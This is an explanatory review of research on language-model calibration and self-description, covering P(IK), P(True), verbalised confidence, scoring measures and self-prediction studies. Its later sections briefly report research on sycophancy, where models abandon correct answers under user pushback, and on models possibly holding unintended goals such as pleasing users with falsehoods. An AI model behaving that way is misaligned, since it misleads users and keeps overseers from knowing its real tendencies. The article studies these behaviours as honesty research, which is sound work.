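# Knowing what you know and describing what you do: calibration research and behavioural self-awareness in language models

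## What it means for a model to be calibrated, and to describe its own behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Since 2022, researchers have studied how well such a model can give correct information about itself. Much of this work concerns a model's answers to two questions: "Will you answer this trivia question correctly?" and "Do you tend to take risks?" The first belongs to calibration research, which compares a model's confidence with its record of right answers. The second belongs to newer research on behavioural self-awareness, which tests whether a model can describe habits it acquired in training. Both answers are statements by a model about itself, but whether they come from the same ability is an open question.

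Suppose a model is asked whether it knows who the third president of the United States was. A reply of "yes" is true if the model then outputs Thomas Jefferson. But models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce Jefferson on one run and James Monroe on the next. The model therefore has to predict how often it will be right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that were correct as the true value. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones has a true value of two thirds. They call a model's forecast of that share P(IK), the probability that "I know". A model can sometimes have a high share of correct answers without knowing much. In an example they credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right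 about three times in four if it names numbers at random.

The risk question has no answer key, because whether "yes" is true depends on how the model itself behaves over many choices. The experimenter therefore has to offer it choices, such as a sure 50 dollars or a coin flip for 120, and count how often it gambles. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) uses very direct prompts for the question itself, including a one-word choice between risk and safety and a self-rating from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking).

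A model's score on a personality questionnaire is a self-report, so it can't be trusted without checking it against the model's choices. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added a fixed vector to the internal activations of four small open-weight models, which shifts a model's output without changing the prompt. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people, or from broad personality profiles, clearly moved the questionnaire scores in 31 of 40 comparisons. The same vectors moved the models' choices in two gambling tasks, one with cards and one with a balloon, in none of 40.

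The trivia question also differs from "Is Thomas Jefferson the right answer?", which has the same correct reply for every model, even one that proposed the name itself. Kadavath and colleagues call a model's probability that a particular proposed answer is correct P(True), and they treat it as a judgement about the world. P(IK) concerns the model, because one model may get a question right that another gets wrong. Both are forms of correctness prediction, which covers any estimate of whether a given model's answer is, or will be, right.

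### The shared vocabulary

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is sampled from those probabilities. An experimenter with access to the probabilities can use them as one measure of the model's confidence. But Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that they measure uncertainty about wording. For example, "Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson" make the same claim but split the probability between them. A method called P(True) avoids this problem by showing the model the question and a proposed answer, with the options True and False, so that the experimenter can read the probability of the single token "True". Lin and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-3 write its confidence into its output, as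 "61%" or "medium". This is called verbalised confidence, and experimenters can collect it from any model that writes text.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts the model's internal weights. Lin and colleagues used it to teach GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers, with examples that paired a question and GPT-3's answer with a suitable confidence. The work on self-description instead uses fine-tuning to give the model a new tendency to report. For example, a model trained on many choices between lotteries, with the risky one always marked as the right response, acquires a general preference for risk.

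A learned policy is a general tendency that a model has acquired through training. It can be much more specific than a taste for risk. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on the decisions of 100 imaginary people, each of whom makes one kind of choice (Macbeth chooses between condos, Thor between refrigerators). Each person weighs five features of the options by randomly drawn amounts, and that set of weights is the policy. A policy report is a model's own statement of its policy. Behavioural self-awareness is the ability to give a correct policy report without examples of the behaviour in the prompt or training on such reports.

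Held-out test data are examples that the experimenter excludes from training. Without them, a model could score well from memory. How much they differ from the training data also matters. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models on six datasets to predict properties of their own output, such as whether a number would be even, and tested them on six others. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, where its median accuracy was 21%, and tested it on questions with several right answers, where its median accuracy was 65%. A model that had only learned to report low confidence would do badly on that test.

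Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion that the training data imply when neither the data nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place labelled "City 50337". When asked what City 50337 was, the model could answer Paris, a fact that no single training example contained. In another task, closer to the risk question, models that had seen only individual flips of a coin could state whether the coin was biased. If the training examples were a model's own choices instead of coin flips, the equivalent statement would be a policy report. Out-of-context reasoning was unreliable, though, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated structures.

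### Scoring confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the answers to which a model gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. The formal condition, which Lin and colleagues take from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, must hold for every p between 0 and 1:

Pr(answer correct | stated probability = p) = p

Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so no single outcome can confirm or refute a reply of "80%". Calibration also doesn't require accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a 110-layer image classifier with a much older 5-layer design and found that the deeper network was more accurate but worse calibrated, because its confidence was well above its accuracy.

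Nobody can check the equation exactly, since a finite test leaves few answers, or none, at any precise value of p. The usual remedy is to sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

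A calibration error of zero is perfect. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so comparing figures from different papers requires care. Under either scheme, errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose a model gives 82% confidence to some answers, of which 72% are right, and 88% to equally many others, of which 98% are right. A bin containing both groups has an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 85%, so its measured error is zero.

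A classifier can also have a low ECE without being accurate. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) notes that a classifier that guesses at random can reach an ECE near zero on a test with equal numbers of each class. For example, flipping a coin for each answer on a true/false quiz and claiming 50% confidence would give an ECE near zero.

Researchers therefore add two other measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always stating 50% gives a score of 0.25. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that every right answer has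 higher confidence than every wrong one.

Suppose two models each answer 140 of 200 trivia questions correctly, or 70%. Model A gives 70% confidence every time. Model B gives 90% confidence on 100 of the questions and gets 90 of those right, and gives 50% confidence on the other 100 and gets 50 right. Both satisfy the calibration equation exactly, but only Model B's confidence shows which answers are more likely to be right.

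Model A's confidence nonetheless does not distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Both get the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

For Model B there are 140 × 60 = 8,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. In 90 × 50 = 4,500 of these pairs, the right answer has a confidence of 90% and the wrong one 50%. Another 90 × 10 + 50 × 50 = 3,400 pairs are ties, which count as half and so add 1,700. The AUROC is therefore 6,200 ÷ 8,400, or about 0.74. The average squared error is 0.09 for the answers at 90% and 0.25 for those at 50%. The two groups are the same size, so the Brier score is the average of these, 0.17.

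Model C gives the same answers as Model B, but with 99% confidence where B has 90% and 95% where B has 50%.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% always | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% or 50% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| C | 99% or 95% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.74 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so Model C's poor calibration doesn't lower its score. The right measure depends on the use. Someone with time to double-check half the answers could use Model C, since most of its mistakes are in the less confident half. But the model is unsafe for someone who sees a single "95%" and acts on it, because half of those answers are wrong. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor ranking, but combines them in one number.

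### Scoring a description of behaviour

A policy report can go through the same machinery once it takes the form of a rate. It is enough to change the event in the calibration equation:

Pr(model picks the risky option | claimed rate = p) = p

If a model claims to gamble on 80% of lottery choices and does so on 85 out of 100, its error is five percentage points. This check is in one respect simpler than checking confidence, because a claimed rate is a statement about a frequency, so a single report can be right or wrong. The measured rate is only an estimate, however. With 100 choices and a rate of 85%, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so a gap of five could easily be noise.

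Unlike a claimed rate of 80%, a self-rating of 80 on a scale of risk appetite has no agreed conversion into a share of choices. It can still be compared with other models' ratings, and a model trained to be more risk-seeking should rate itself above one trained to be more cautious. Where the policy is a set of weights, Plunkett and colleagues estimate the weights statistically from the model's choices and correlate them with the weights that the model reports.

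The contrast between Models A and B also applies to self-description. Suppose a model gambles on 90% of choices when the stakes are small and on 50% when they are large. With equal numbers of each, "I take the risky option about 70% of the time" is true, but it omits how the rate depends on the stakes, which is what a user would most want to know. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) can detect this omission because it measures a model's behaviour separately under many conditions and asks the model to predict the rate for each. In its test of sycophancy (giving in to the user), each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back.

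Blandfort and Pawar score the predictions in three ways. Correlation across conditions plays roughly the same role as AUROC, and a constant prediction scores zero. Mean absolute error gives the average size of the error. Signed bias shows whether predictions are too high or too low on average, which matters when a model might understate the behaviour. In the lottery example, the flat report of 70% has a correlation of zero, a mean absolute error of 0.20 and a signed bias of zero, since it is too low for small stakes by as much as it is too high for large ones. Because noisy measurements lower even a perfect predictor's score, Blandfort and Pawar also estimate the highest correlation the noise allows and drop cases where there is almost nothing to predict.

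### Self-knowledge and privileged access

A good score on these measures shows that a model's statements about itself are true, but not where the model got the information. Self-knowledge in the wide sense covers any true statement a model makes about itself, whatever the source. Privileged access is a narrower term for information that a model has about itself and that an outside model cannot get from the same data.

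*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from outward signs. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, give a contrasting example in which an experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. If the sleeper then says "I have a fever", they are making a true statement about themselves, but anyone in the room could have read the same thing off the thermometer.

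A language model's statements about itself often come from its training data. Binder and colleagues give the example "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", which a model may have learned in fine-tuning. The source of "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" is less clear. If the model's training included a lot of negative feedback on such problems, another model could draw the same conclusion from the same data. If it included none, the statement may rest on information that only the model has.

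Definitions of introspection differ over whether it requires privileged access to one's own states. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) require only an accurate report that is causally linked to the internal state it describes, partly because philosophers dispute privileged access even for humans. They tested whether a model could write a sentence and then judge whether its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is, was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated the test with four models and found that a request for a "crazy" sentence nearly always led to "high" and a request for a factual one to "low", whatever the real setting. Models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's. Song and colleagues conclude that introspection should mean a process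 more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. They make the strong practical argument that if an outsider does as well by the same method, one may as well use the outsider.

Binder and colleagues use a different criterion. They require that a stronger model, given the first model's training data, fail to report the fact. In practice, they compare self-prediction with cross-prediction. In self-prediction, a model predicts some property of the output it would give to a prompt, without answering the prompt. In cross-prediction, a different model trained on the first one's behaviour makes the same prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the results on privileged access so far as mixed.

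The worry applies to both opening questions. Model B may be confident on the 100 questions about capital cities and doubtful on the 100 about minor Victorian poets, but any competent outsider could see which set is harder and earn the same AUROC without knowing anything about Model B. Kadavath and colleagues concede that P(IK) training might teach a model how hard a question is in general. On the risk question, a model might describe how AI assistants usually behave and be right only because it is a typical one. Blandfort and Pawar control for this by asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and they look for knowledge specific to the model only in the gap between the two scores.

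## Early experiments on models predicting their own correctness

Before 2022, most calibration researchers treated a network's output probabilities as its confidence, compared them with its results, and corrected them from outside the network. In 2022, Lin et al. and Kadavath et al. instead had language models judge whether their own answers were right. Earlier work had left them with the problems that networks were often overconfident and that a language model's probabilities applied to particular strings of words.

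### Calibration before 2022

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that image and text classifiers typically had a calibration error between 4 and 10%, and that the error grew as networks became deeper and wider. They suspect that the usual training objective is partly responsible. A network improves its training score by giving more probability to the right label, so once it labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can only improve further by becoming more confident. It then becomes more confident on new images too, although it is less accurate on them.

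Their remedy, temperature scaling, needs one number. A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

At the normal temperature, T = 1, two classes with scores of 2 and 0 get probabilities of 88% and 12%. At T = 2, they get 73% and 27%. The same class still has the highest probability, so accuracy doesn't change. Guo and colleagues chose T on held-out images and cut the calibration error of their 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% on a set of images in 100 categories. A single temperature could reduce the error this much only because the network's overconfidence was about the same everywhere.

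Language models were badly calibrated too. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5 and two other models on questions with a list of candidate answers. To measure a model's confidence in an answer, they multiplied the probabilities of its tokens and divided by the total for all the candidates. A version of T5 fine-tuned for question answering got 77% of the questions right on one group of multiple-choice tests, with a calibration error of 0.095. On a much harder test, its accuracy fell to 44% and its calibration error rose to 0.222. When asked which process has oxygen and sugar as its products, it gave practically all its probability to respiration and none to photosynthesis, the correct answer. A version with 11 billion parameters (adjustable weights) was better calibrated than one with 3 billion, whereas greater size had not improved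 calibration in Guo and colleagues' classifiers.

Part of the trouble was that the probability a model gave an answer depended on its wording. One question said that Addison had practised for months before signing up for a driving test, and asked for a word to describe him. The right answer, "devoted", got a probability of 0.04. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with "dedicated", which means almost the same thing, the probability rose to 0.94. Lin and colleagues contrast this with a person who thinks a vaccine will probably work, whose confidence is about the vaccine, not the word "vaccine".

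Jiang and colleagues tried to measure the probability a model assigns to a claim, rather than to one wording of it. They paraphrased each candidate answer by translating it into German and back, then summed the probabilities of all the versions. This improved calibration a little on multiple-choice questions. The method is only practical for short answers because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a complex claim has too many paraphrases to list.

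### From lettered choices to P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, avoided the wording problem by giving each answer a letter. For example, a prompt might contain the question "Who was the first US president?" with the options (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. The model only has to output a letter, so probability is no longer split among different phrasings of the same answer.

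They tested four models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on a large public collection of tasks called BIG Bench. The largest was well calibrated, and five solved examples in the prompt improved its calibration further. Calibration was worse when the models had to write out the whole answer. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the tasks, so the good calibration didn't simply come from easy questions.

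A model can do well on such a test by comparing the options, though, for example by choosing Washington over Michael Jackson. To check whether the models could judge an answer on its own, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 solved examples didn't fix this.

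They then removed the alternatives and asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false. Half of the proposed answers were right, and half were wrong options from the same tests. The largest model was well calibrated again, except that it was overconfident when its probability was close to 0 or 1. A true/false question also requires judging a single answer, so the earlier failure probably had more to do with the phrase "none of the above" than with an inability to make such judgements.

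P(True) is a form of self-evaluation when the model wrote the proposed answer itself. This is harder than judging another model's answer, because a model's mistakes are answers it was fairly likely to produce. Models of every size were better at separating right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Without solved examples from the same task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to stay near 50%. On arithmetic, it was above 50% for almost every answer, right or wrong. With 20 solved examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, but its AUROC improved much less. The model was already giving right answers a higher P(True) than wrong ones, and the examples mainly brought those values closer to the actual rates of correctness.

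P(True) also improved when the model could see several of its own attempts. In one example, the model is given the question of who the third US president was, along with five sampled answers (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington), and has to judge whether Monroe is right. Extra samples helped considerably on trivia, arithmetic and LAMBADA, a task in which the model supplies a missing word in a story. They helped less with computer programs and worked solutions to maths problems, probably because short answers repeat, so the model can see which one it gives most often, whereas two long solutions are rarely the same.

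Agreement among a model's sampled answers is a weak guide to correctness on its own. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question and measured how varied they were. Varied answers were more often wrong on trivia, but on programming tasks variety got worse at predicting success as models grew, because the larger models often wrote many different programs that all worked.

P(True) is useful in practice if it can filter out mistakes. When Kadavath and colleagues kept only the answers with a P(True) above 50%, accuracy was substantially higher than across all answers, and the gap widened with model size. This suggests that the models' ability to check answers improved faster with size than their ability to produce them.

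### Training a model to predict P(IK)

Unlike P(True), which requires an answer to judge, P(IK) is predicted from the question alone, and Kadavath and colleagues had to train the model to predict it. They added a value head, a small extra output that turns the model's internal activations at the end of the question into a probability. In early experiments they also tried having the model write a percentage. They hoped solved examples would help this method on unfamiliar tasks, but saw no major gain and set it aside.

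The training labels came from the model's own record. For a question that the model answered correctly in 20 of 30 samples, the training set contained 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". No label contains the fraction two thirds, but the training objective leads to it. If k of the 30 answers are right and the head outputs p, the total loss is

−k log p − (30 − k) log(1 − p)

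Setting the derivative to zero gives p = k ÷ 30, so the best forecast is the model's actual success rate on that question. The head can't memorise a rate for questions it has never seen, so it has to rely on whatever distinguishes the questions the model usually gets right.

Kadavath and colleagues trained the 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and found that P(IK) was very well calibrated on held-out TriviaQA questions. They then tested it without further training on other tasks, including GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and a programming task that involves completing Python functions so that they pass their tests. For comparison, they also trained a version on every task except GSM8K.

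| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on all but GSM8K | Brier, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier, trained on all but GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

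For these scores, a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

The arithmetic row shows that the training transferred unevenly. The model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities were much less accurate. Training on arithmetic raised the AUROC only slightly but cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042.

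On LAMBADA the ranking was also poor, with an AUROC of 0.606, not far above chance. The Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by always giving 50%, because it gave nearly every passage a low P(IK), including those it could complete. On GSM8K the Brier score of 0.200 is misleadingly good. The model failed most of these problems, so giving them all low forecasts would score well, and the AUROC of 0.624 is the better guide. Training on the other tasks raised the AUROC to 0.752, but the forecasts went from mostly too low to too high.

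So the training had taught the model more than a list of familiar trivia topics, but it had not taught the model to judge its own ability in general. These scores also do not show that what it learned is specific to that model, and a comparison of two models trained on different text gave only slight evidence of this.

P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. The 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, even though they had trained the model to predict P(IK) only on questions without source texts. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised P(IK) on average, and short ones raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short text.

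On GSM8K problems, P(IK) also generally rose as hints in the prompt included more of a correct solution. Flawed solutions that led to a wrong answer raised it less, although they still partly misled the model. Hints for a different problem lowered it. P(IK) therefore reflects, at least roughly, the model's chance of answering correctly given the prompt, and not only what it learned in training.

### CalibratedMath and confidence in words

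Two months before Kadavath and colleagues' paper, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write its confidence next to its answer. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths were so unlike a person's. It could beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than them at problems like 2 × 3 × 7. A model that only copied how people express doubt would therefore be badly calibrated.

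Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 tasks, including addition, rounding, finding remainders and naming prime numbers. Lin and colleagues divided the tasks into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. Addition alone has 24 levels of difficulty. For training they used the sub-tasks based on addition and subtraction, and collected GPT-3's answers to 100 questions from each. The confidence label for every answer in a sub-task was GPT-3's accuracy on that sub-task:

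label = right answers in the sub-task ÷ all answers in the sub-task

If GPT-3 got 61 of the 100 questions in a group right, all 100 answers got the label "61%", including the 39 wrong ones. This is cruder than Kadavath and colleagues' method, which measures a success rate for each question. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. They stopped training after about 2,700 examples, when fitting the group labels more closely no longer improved GPT-3's confidence estimates for individual answers.

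In another version, GPT-3 expressed its confidence with one of five words, each standing for a range of 20 percentage points. Lin and colleagues found that arbitrary names, such as "john" and "sam", worked very slightly better than words running from "lowest" to "highest". GPT-3 evidently learned what each word stood for from the training examples and didn't much need the words' ordinary meanings.

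They compared the written percentages with two measures based on token probabilities and a constant baseline. The answer logit is the probability GPT-3 gives to its own answer, without special training. The indirect logit is a trained version of P(True), in which GPT-3 sees its answer and learns to predict "true" or "false". The constant baseline always gives the probability that scored best on the training questions. The table shows the mean squared error (the Brier score multiplied by 100) on two groups of questions not used in training.

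| Source of confidence | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Written percentage | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 15.3 |

The answer logit measures the probability of a string of words rather than of a claim, which explains much of the reversal between the columns. A typical Multi-answer question asks for any prime number smaller than 100, of which there are 25. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 25 would be certain to answer correctly, but whichever number it named would have a probability of only 4%, so the answer logit would greatly understate the model's confidence. A Multiply-divide question such as 8 × 64 has one right answer, which GPT-3 would normally write as "512". For these questions, the probability of the string is a fair measure of confidence in the claim, and the answer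 logit did better than the written percentage.

The indirect logit also did badly on Multi-answer. The wording problem can't explain this, because the indirect logit is a judgement about whether the answer is true. Lin and colleagues think it probably fitted the training questions too closely.

The written percentages were a modest advance. On Multi-answer, always writing "50%" would have scored 25.0, not much worse than GPT-3's 22.0. GPT-3 rightly wrote higher percentages for these easier questions, but they were still too low. On Multiply-divide, it did no better than the constant baseline.

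When Lin and colleagues reversed the training, teaching GPT-3 on multiplication and division and testing it on Multi-answer, its written percentages had an error of 36.3, only slightly below the answer logit's 37.4. GPT-3 had been wrong on most of its training questions, so labels above 50% were rare, but most Multi-answer questions needed them. GPT-3 also seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in its training examples, so it couldn't easily give higher ones.

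GPT-3 learned to state its confidence as a percentage from surprisingly few examples. With 50 in the prompt and no fine-tuning, it was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned version, at least when Lin and colleagues averaged over its five most probable percentages instead of taking the top one. It is less clear what GPT-3 based these percentages on, though their tests suggest it used more than simple cues such as the length of the numbers in the question.

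### How well current models state their confidence

Today's chat models will give a percentage on request, without special training, but it may not reflect how often they are right. Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with models that had only learned to continue text. They also tested one that had undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback, the further training that makes a model a helpful assistant, and found that its token probabilities were badly miscalibrated. Rescaling them with a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. Users of a commercial model often can't see its token probabilities, so they can't rescale them and have to rely on what the model writes.

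*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its 200 multiple-choice questions are private, so the models can't have seen them in training. Some require spatial reasoning or precise calculation. Others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model has no way to find out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. For each question, the models chose one of four answers and gave a probability that it was right.

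Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Someone who guessed at random and always gave 25% confidence would expect a score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. It gave nearly every answer a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%, and was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions. The better models were underconfident on the unanswerable questions, where they usually gave 25% but guessed right more often than that.

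The best scores are less impressive than they look because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had given 82.7% as its confidence every time, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173, or about 0.143. Its actual score was 0.04 better. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. A constant 70.5% would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence cut the error by about half. This is only one person, but the volunteer's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than Gemini's did, even though the two Brier scores were nearly equal.

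More reasoning before the answer seems to help on questions of this kind. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was worst at the lowest level, at 0.141, compared with 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at the high level. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length are better calibrated, and that the benefit comes from the reasoning itself. Models without this training also became better calibrated when their prompt contained three examples of slow, step-by-step thinking.

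Models do worse when they predict whether they will complete a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along, and reasoning models did no better than others. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling successes from failures, although Anthropic's Claude models improved. This needn't conflict with *ConfidenceBench*, where the larger model of each generation had the lower Brier score, because a more accurate model can have a lower Brier score even if its confidence is no more informative.

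Barkan and colleagues also let models decline tasks where failure carried a penalty. The models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too optimistic, so the choices were poor. When the prompt included examples of their own failures, some models became less overconfident and chose better as a result, but others didn't.

Models can still be overconfident after finishing a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had completed its attempts estimated its chance of success at 77% on average, when the true rate was 22%. Asking the model to look for bugs in its work reduced the overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

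Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, extended the P(IK) question to research mathematics. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. It then spent about three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. An audit removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, leaving 87. The model had given these an average probability of 61.7%, and it settled nine (10.3%).

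The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had said 50% every time. But its AUROC was 0.714, so it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved than to those it didn't. It solved four of the 17 problems (24%) to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could therefore have used the probabilities to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many it would solve.

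The error is so large partly because a model that selects the problems it rates most highly will also tend to select those it has overrated, and the study has no forecasts below 50% to set against them. The ranking result rests on only nine successes, which weren't independent because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Khaitan and colleagues also tested only one model in one field. Still, Barkan and colleagues found the same combination of useful ranking and inflated probabilities across many models on more ordinary tasks.

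## From predicting correctness to predicting behaviour

Experimenters can ask a language model to predict more about its answer than whether it will be correct. For example, they can ask whether the answer will be an even number, or whether it will recommend the more profitable of two options. Binder and colleagues asked models such questions in October 2024, two years after the first P(IK) experiments. Their study took some of its aims, people and tools from the calibration papers of 2022. It resembles those papers in other ways too, but the evidence that they influenced those similarities is weaker.

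### Honesty as a common aim

Kadavath and colleagues studied calibration as a step towards honest AI. They use "honesty" loosely for several overlapping things: truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, faithful explanation and not learning to lie. For them, self-knowledge includes accurately predicting one's "own behavior and reasoning" as well as knowing which questions one can answer. Their experiments dealt only with what models know, but they hoped to build on calibration to reach self-knowledge. They argue that a model that gives calibrated replies to "Do you know the answer to this?" must know something about what it knows.

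Lin and colleagues had a more demanding idea of honesty, in which a model can put into words everything it represents internally and never misrepresents it. If such a model held a false belief or had a malign aim, it could report this to people, who could then address it. They also noted that good calibration doesn't guarantee this kind of honesty, because a model could imitate a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. They thought this unlikely for GPT-3, since its calibration carried over to quite different questions.

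Owain Evans, an author of that paper, gave much the same reason for studying self-prediction when Filan (2025) interviewed him for the AI safety podcast AXRP. A model might develop a goal that nobody intended, such as pleasing the user even when that means saying false things. An honest model with access to this fact about itself could report the goal. Calibration research was not the study's only source, however. Evans also had a reason that owes little to it. People find out whether someone is in pain partly by asking, but a language model's "I'm suffering" is little evidence if it only repeats something from the training text. Binder and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper on what models might be able to tell people about themselves, written by Ethan Perez and Robert Long, who are both co-authors of the study.

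The calibration and self-prediction papers have some authors in common. Evans is the last author on both Lin and colleagues' paper and Binder and colleagues' later one, and according to the later paper, the study was his idea. He also commented on a draft of Kadavath and colleagues' paper. Perez helped with the experiments and design of that paper, and two years later he helped start the self-prediction project.

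Binder and colleagues name research on whether models "know what they know" as the line of work closest to their own, and treat it as a variant of self-prediction. "Would your answer be correct?" and "Would your answer be even?" both ask about a property of an output that the model hasn't yet produced. But knowing what the model would answer is enough to tell whether the answer is even, whereas telling whether it is correct also requires knowledge of the world. A model might predict that it would name "James Monroe" as the third president, and so know the second letter of its answer, without knowing that the third president was Jefferson.

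### Asking a model about an output it has not produced

One of the prompts is "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji". Suppose the model answers "Togo". In a separate conversation, the experimenter quotes the prompt and asks the model what the second character of its response would be. The right answer is "o". Binder and colleagues call this a hypothetical question. They check the reply by running the quoted prompt at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from the model's choice of words.

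They ask for a property of the output because, if asked for the output itself, the model could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and answer the quoted prompt. They also don't let the model reason in writing before it replies, since it could then write "Togo" and read off the second letter.

Other questions ask whether the next number in a sequence would be odd or even, whether the model would pick B or D in a multiple-choice test, and whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option when advising a business, for example on charging customers for software updates. Many of the prompts deliberately have no correct answer. Evans explained to Filan that a question like "What is one plus one?" would be useless because every model gives the same answer, so any model could predict any other. There is no correct way to continue "dog, panda, bird", so models continue it differently.

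Binder and colleagues collected a model's actual outputs, extracted the properties, and fine-tuned the model on 30,000 examples of hypothetical questions paired with the correct answers. They drew the examples from six datasets and tested the model on the six held-out ones.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% |
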